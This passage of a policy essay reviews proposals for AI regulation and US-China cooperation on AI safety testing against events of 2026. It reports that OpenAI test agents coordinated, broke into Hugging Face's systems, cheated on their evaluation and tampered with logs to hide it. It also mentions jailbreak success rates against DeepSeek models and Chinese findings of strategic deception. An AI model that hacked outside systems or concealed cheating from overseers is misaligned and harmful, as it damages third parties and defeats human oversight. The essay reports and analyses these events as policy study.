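They also predicted that regulation would return after a disaster, such as an attack by a rogue agent, an AI system that acts on its own against its developers' wishes. Something close to such an attack happened five months later, in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models.

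Chris Painter, the president of METR, described the episode at the same hearing. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills. Around 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter described the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of that larger effort.

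Politicians from both parties reacted quickly. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). At the hearing, Hawley argued that companies should pay for damage their systems cause. The worry about China remained. Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which controls the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

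Senate negotiators also began drafting a bill close to what Elbaum and Mallaby had proposed. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge the government's decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

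Even the power to veto a model's release would probably not have prevented the break-in, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing the agents. Hobbhahn's advice to the senators better covers harm done before release, because it includes independent evaluations throughout development and closer monitoring during training and testing as well as after release.

The prediction was about half right. Regulation returned to the agenda, but it began to do so before the break-in, with Mythos in April and Trump's order in June. Mallaby told Goldsmith that Mythos and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had revived the subject. Officials reacted to what a model could do before anyone had used it to cause a disaster. The Hugging Face incident then added urgency, but the White House's first response was mild. In August it finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which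 was still voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that officials had still not published it by 10 September.

The response has also done little to improve coordination between countries, which was the essay's original question. The investigations and bills are American and mostly concern American companies.

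Binding federal rules now depend on a divided government. Democrats plan bills on independent testing and liability when they take control of Congress in January 2027, and Van Hollen has made mandatory evaluations part of his campaign to lead the Senate, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters in November that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. That was almost four months after the break-in, so he evidently thought a worse event might still be needed.

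## Whether the United States and China can cooperate: Huq, and Knight and Singer

A law passed in Washington would not bind Chinese laboratories, whose models people can misuse anywhere. Two *Foreign Affairs* essays differ on how much the American and Chinese governments can do together about such dangers. In *A World Divided Over Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, expected conflict. Christina Knight and Scott Singer argued in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) that the rivals could still help each other test their models for dangers.

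Huq found it startling that China, the United States and the European Union had all signed the Bletchley Declaration, since they so often disagree about regulation. He granted that Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and China's recent regulations also had similar aims, as all three tried to prevent misuse of AI without holding back innovation. But governments were also fighting over the inputs to AI and the rules that govern them, and he expected this to divide the world into rival regulatory blocs.

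### Four areas of conflict

The best-known fight is over chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of advanced chips and chip-making technology. The rule also covers manufacturers anywhere in the world that use American software or technology. China responded in August 2023 by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need, and two months later the Biden administration widened the US controls. Huq saw little in international law to stop this cycle of restrictions. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules barely constrain export controls, and Trump had disabled the WTO's appeals body in his first term by blocking appointments.

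Huq was right to expect the United States and China to separate on chips. The controls survived the change from Biden to Trump, and in November 2026 the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry.

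His second area is technical standards, the shared specifications that let parts from different makers work together. American and European officials and firms had long dominated the bodies that set digital technology standards, and China was working to change that. By 2019 it had reached 89 standards agreements with 39 countries and regions. After American sanctions on the telecoms company Huawei that year, China set energy-efficiency standards for data centres that were incompatible with Western ones. Huq also thought it telling that the AI Act relies on three European standards bodies instead of international ones.

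This evidence is weaker because the agreements and the data-centre standards cover digital technology in general and predate the current AI boom. The EU also uses the same three bodies for products from toys to medical devices, so its choice of them for AI was probably routine rather than the deliberate break with America and China that Huq took it for.

Huq's own evidence on data is mixed. Developers need huge general collections to train a model and smaller specialised ones to adapt it to a job, so he expected countries to compete for both. Yet India had relaxed its limits on sending data abroad, and China seemed to be easing its own. The United States, surprisingly, moved the other way. In October 2023 it dropped its long-standing demand at the WTO for free flows of data across borders, and Huq feared that free movement of data would now have no powerful advocate. American policy has since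 gone further, with a Justice Department rule restricting bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China since April 2025.

The last conflict is over who can make a company reveal how its algorithms work. The AI Act gives officials access to the inner workings of certain models, and China makes firms register theirs. Biden's executive order required disclosures about the most capable models, while American trade deals barred other governments from demanding source code and algorithms. Huq wrote that Washington seemed to want disclosure at home and to forbid it abroad. Trump ended the domestic requirement when he rescinded the order. Since then, officials in Washington have concentrated on testing what finished models can do. A tester can find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack by asking it to, without seeing its code.

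Huq inferred from these four conflicts that countries would grow suspicious of one another and find it harder to gather information about AI and assess its risks. A dangerous model built in one bloc could then undermine another's rules. Some global solutions, such as an intergovernmental panel on AI, might become impossible.

That example no longer holds, because the UN now has such a panel. The United States voted against it, so Huq had reason to doubt that the great powers would act together. But experts from many countries still assessed the evidence jointly, despite rival laws on chips and data.

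Observers still disagree about how far apart the two powers are. In July 2025 they produced AI plans within days of each other. Just Security, an American online journal on national security law, found the plans growing closer in three core policy areas. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* found fundamentally different visions, with China treating AI as state-led infrastructure and the United States relying on private enterprise and alliances among democracies. Both readings fit Huq's argument, because he had already said that the two governments' aims were similar, and if both want to lead the world in AI, that shared aim makes them rivals.

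### Why the Geneva dialogue achieved little

Shortly before Bletchley, Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, called in *Foreign Affairs* for separate talks between the United States and China. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison 2023) proposed that Biden and Xi meet privately that November in San Francisco, and that an advisory group of scientists from both countries prepare further talks. Kissinger and Allison thought only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models, which gave the two countries a short time to set limits. They saw the Bletchley summit as one part of a wider conversation.

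Kissinger and Allison's model was the Cold War, when two enemies built up their arsenals and still found interests in common. They listed three ways AI is different: private companies build it, it spreads too fast for long negotiations, and inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles. These differences are a serious problem for any form of arms control, since neither side could tell whether the other was keeping an agreement. *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply in an Australian defence think tank's publication, The Strategist, argued that Beijing was also unlikely to help Washington stop dangerous AI from spreading while American chip controls were aimed at China itself.

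Biden and Xi did meet that November and agreed to bring government experts together. This led to the Geneva dialogue of 14 May 2024, which produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

Knight and Singer think the dialogue failed because the two sides sent different kinds of people to discuss different things. By their account, Washington sent technical experts from inside the government who wanted to talk about technical risk, while Beijing sent diplomats who wanted to talk about political risk and were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls.

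This looks too simple, because neither delegation was purely technical or purely diplomatic. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), China's team included its ministries of science and industry, its planning agency and its internet regulator, alongside two foreign-policy bodies. The American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls. A Chinese diplomat chaired the meeting with a State Department envoy and a White House official, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. The Americans may well have known more about AI models, however.

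There is better evidence that the priorities clashed. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, reported for the Associated Press that American envoys complained about Chinese misuse of AI and Chinese officials about American restrictions. American officials had also ruled out technical collaboration, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, a summary of reporting by the *Washington Post*, so even delegations made up of engineers could not have done what Knight and Singer now recommend.

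Six months later, Biden and Xi did agree that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, formerly Biden's national security adviser, called this their first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI.

### Sharing how to test but not what the tests find

Knight and Singer argue for trying again because a person could use a model from either country to harm people in both. They cite American government research on models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Standard jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) drew harmful responses from these models 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American ones. If that is right, Americans have a direct interest in better Chinese safeguards. But DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a user can remove any safeguards the models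 have. Elbaum and Mallaby hoped the two countries would eventually reach an agreement about open-weight models.

Knight and Singer want the two governments to share how they look for dangers without sharing what they find. Both use red teams, which attack a model's safety controls to expose weaknesses. Officials could compare how they organise these teams, use other language models to carry out some of the attacks, and test models that browse the web or write code on their own, without revealing the specific attacks that worked.

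The same rule would apply to laboratory studies. Researchers can test whether a model helps people make a dangerous compound by comparing what people achieve with its advice to what they achieve with published literature alone, and they can use a harmless experiment in place of the dangerous one. The two countries could discuss laboratory security and the choice of a safe substitute, but each would keep secret the methods its experts used to get help from the model. They could also discuss filters and usage limits outside a model, but not anything that requires access to its inner workings.

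It may be harder to separate methods from findings than this suggests. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that many safety technologies have other uses. An automated test of hacking skill, for example, can also train that skill, because a developer can run a model through it repeatedly and reinforce whatever scores well. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, a colleague of Singer's at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that the line between testing for an ability and building it can be fine. He would share techniques that improve safety far more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure either figure that precisely, but the rule would still let officials discuss laboratory security and keep the hacking test to themselves.

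Such exchanges are worth little if China has nothing to contribute. Knight and Singer concede that Beijing has mostly worked on "content security", which means stopping models from producing politically unwelcome material, but they think its interests are widening. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a major state-backed research institution, evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of frontier risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and warning signs that several would strategically deceive people. That September, Chinese authorities updated their AI safety framework, which warns about weapons, AI that copies itself beyond human control, and misuse of open-weight models.

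The Shanghai evaluation is good evidence that China has researchers who can do this work, but it doesn't show that any company delayed or changed a model as a result. Knight and Singer themselves write that talk about AI risk in China is still more common than action. Sheehan is more impressed by Chinese regulators, who have built a system of compulsory registration and testing without dramatically slowing innovation. He thinks Americans could learn from its procedures while rejecting its censorship.

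Knight and Singer cite gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins to make them resistant to HIV. After an international outcry, the Chinese government punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to children, and set up a national ethics committee. Outside pressure evidently helped to change Chinese rules. Unlike a more capable AI model, though, edited babies gave China no obvious advantage over the United States.

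Knight and Singer want a narrow conversation that continues whatever the state of the wider relationship. They would invite researchers who are close to government but outside it, and they suggest the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. This resembles the scientists' group that Kissinger and Allison wanted, which was missing from the Geneva talks.

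They also suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could discuss risk management with each power separately and keep some contact going when relations are bad. The institute has the expertise, but Beijing may not see Britain as neutral, since it has tested models jointly with the United States and neither country signed the Paris statement. American companies may also hesitate to show the institute unreleased models if the same staff then talk to Beijing.

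### Talks alongside the rivalry

Huq could be right about chips, data and law, and Knight and Singer could still be right about testing. A country that gives up chips loses an advantage, and common rules would require at least one country to change its laws. But two countries with strict export controls and completely different data laws can still share knowledge of how to test a model, such as how to organise a red team. Huq was therefore too quick to conclude that divided law leads to ignorance about risk.

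Still, the chip war could ruin safety talks if one side used the talks to bargain over chips. In Geneva, China had complained about American restrictions, and it might offer to do more on safety in exchange for looser export controls. Sheehan thinks the United States should reject any such offer, because a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and uses the talks to improve its methods and learn what the other is doing. American officials can't take a Chinese promise at face value, but this approach doesn't depend on trust, because in a long technical discussion they can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

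The United States and China have some historical reason to start talking before there is much to agree on. During the Cold War, American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. RAND found that earlier contact had helped this exchange succeed, and that the lack of such contact had impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

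### The dialogue and the new chip rule of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Singer (2026) wrote that week that there would never be a good time for American and Chinese diplomacy on AI, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was also hopeful about the long-term prospects. After the visit, the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI.

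On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Knight, Singer and Sheehan had all wanted issues like these kept separate.

Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week. In public, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Meanwhile, their officials were discussing guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments then confirmed they would set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue",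 using Trump's preferred term for AI.

If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power grid, a quick message through the channel might persuade Beijing that the breach was an accident, not an attack. But the company would first have to notice the breach and tell its own government, and in July OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. The governments have also not made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

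In a speech on 10 November, Bessent came very close to Knight and Singer's proposal. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but they had not yet agreed to do so. The AI talks are also far from the insulated channel Knight and Singer wanted. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, is their public face, and leaders discuss AI at the same summits as tariffs and farm purchases, so a trade quarrel could easily interrupt the talks.

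Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new rule covers advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to get round the export controls Huq described by renting computing power instead of importing hardware. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the timing made the rule a small test of whether the two governments could keep their dispute over chips separate from AI safety, and the meeting went ahead as planned.

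In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He described the agreement both as requiring humans to take part in any military decision that AI makes and as barring AI from acting on its own in major military actions. The second version is much weaker because it leaves out smaller strikes and could allow a commander to approve an operation and let AI choose the targets. Neither government had explained how the agreement would work by 28 November, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

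Even the weaker version covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect it. In the same interview, he called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with their tariff truce still unsettled.
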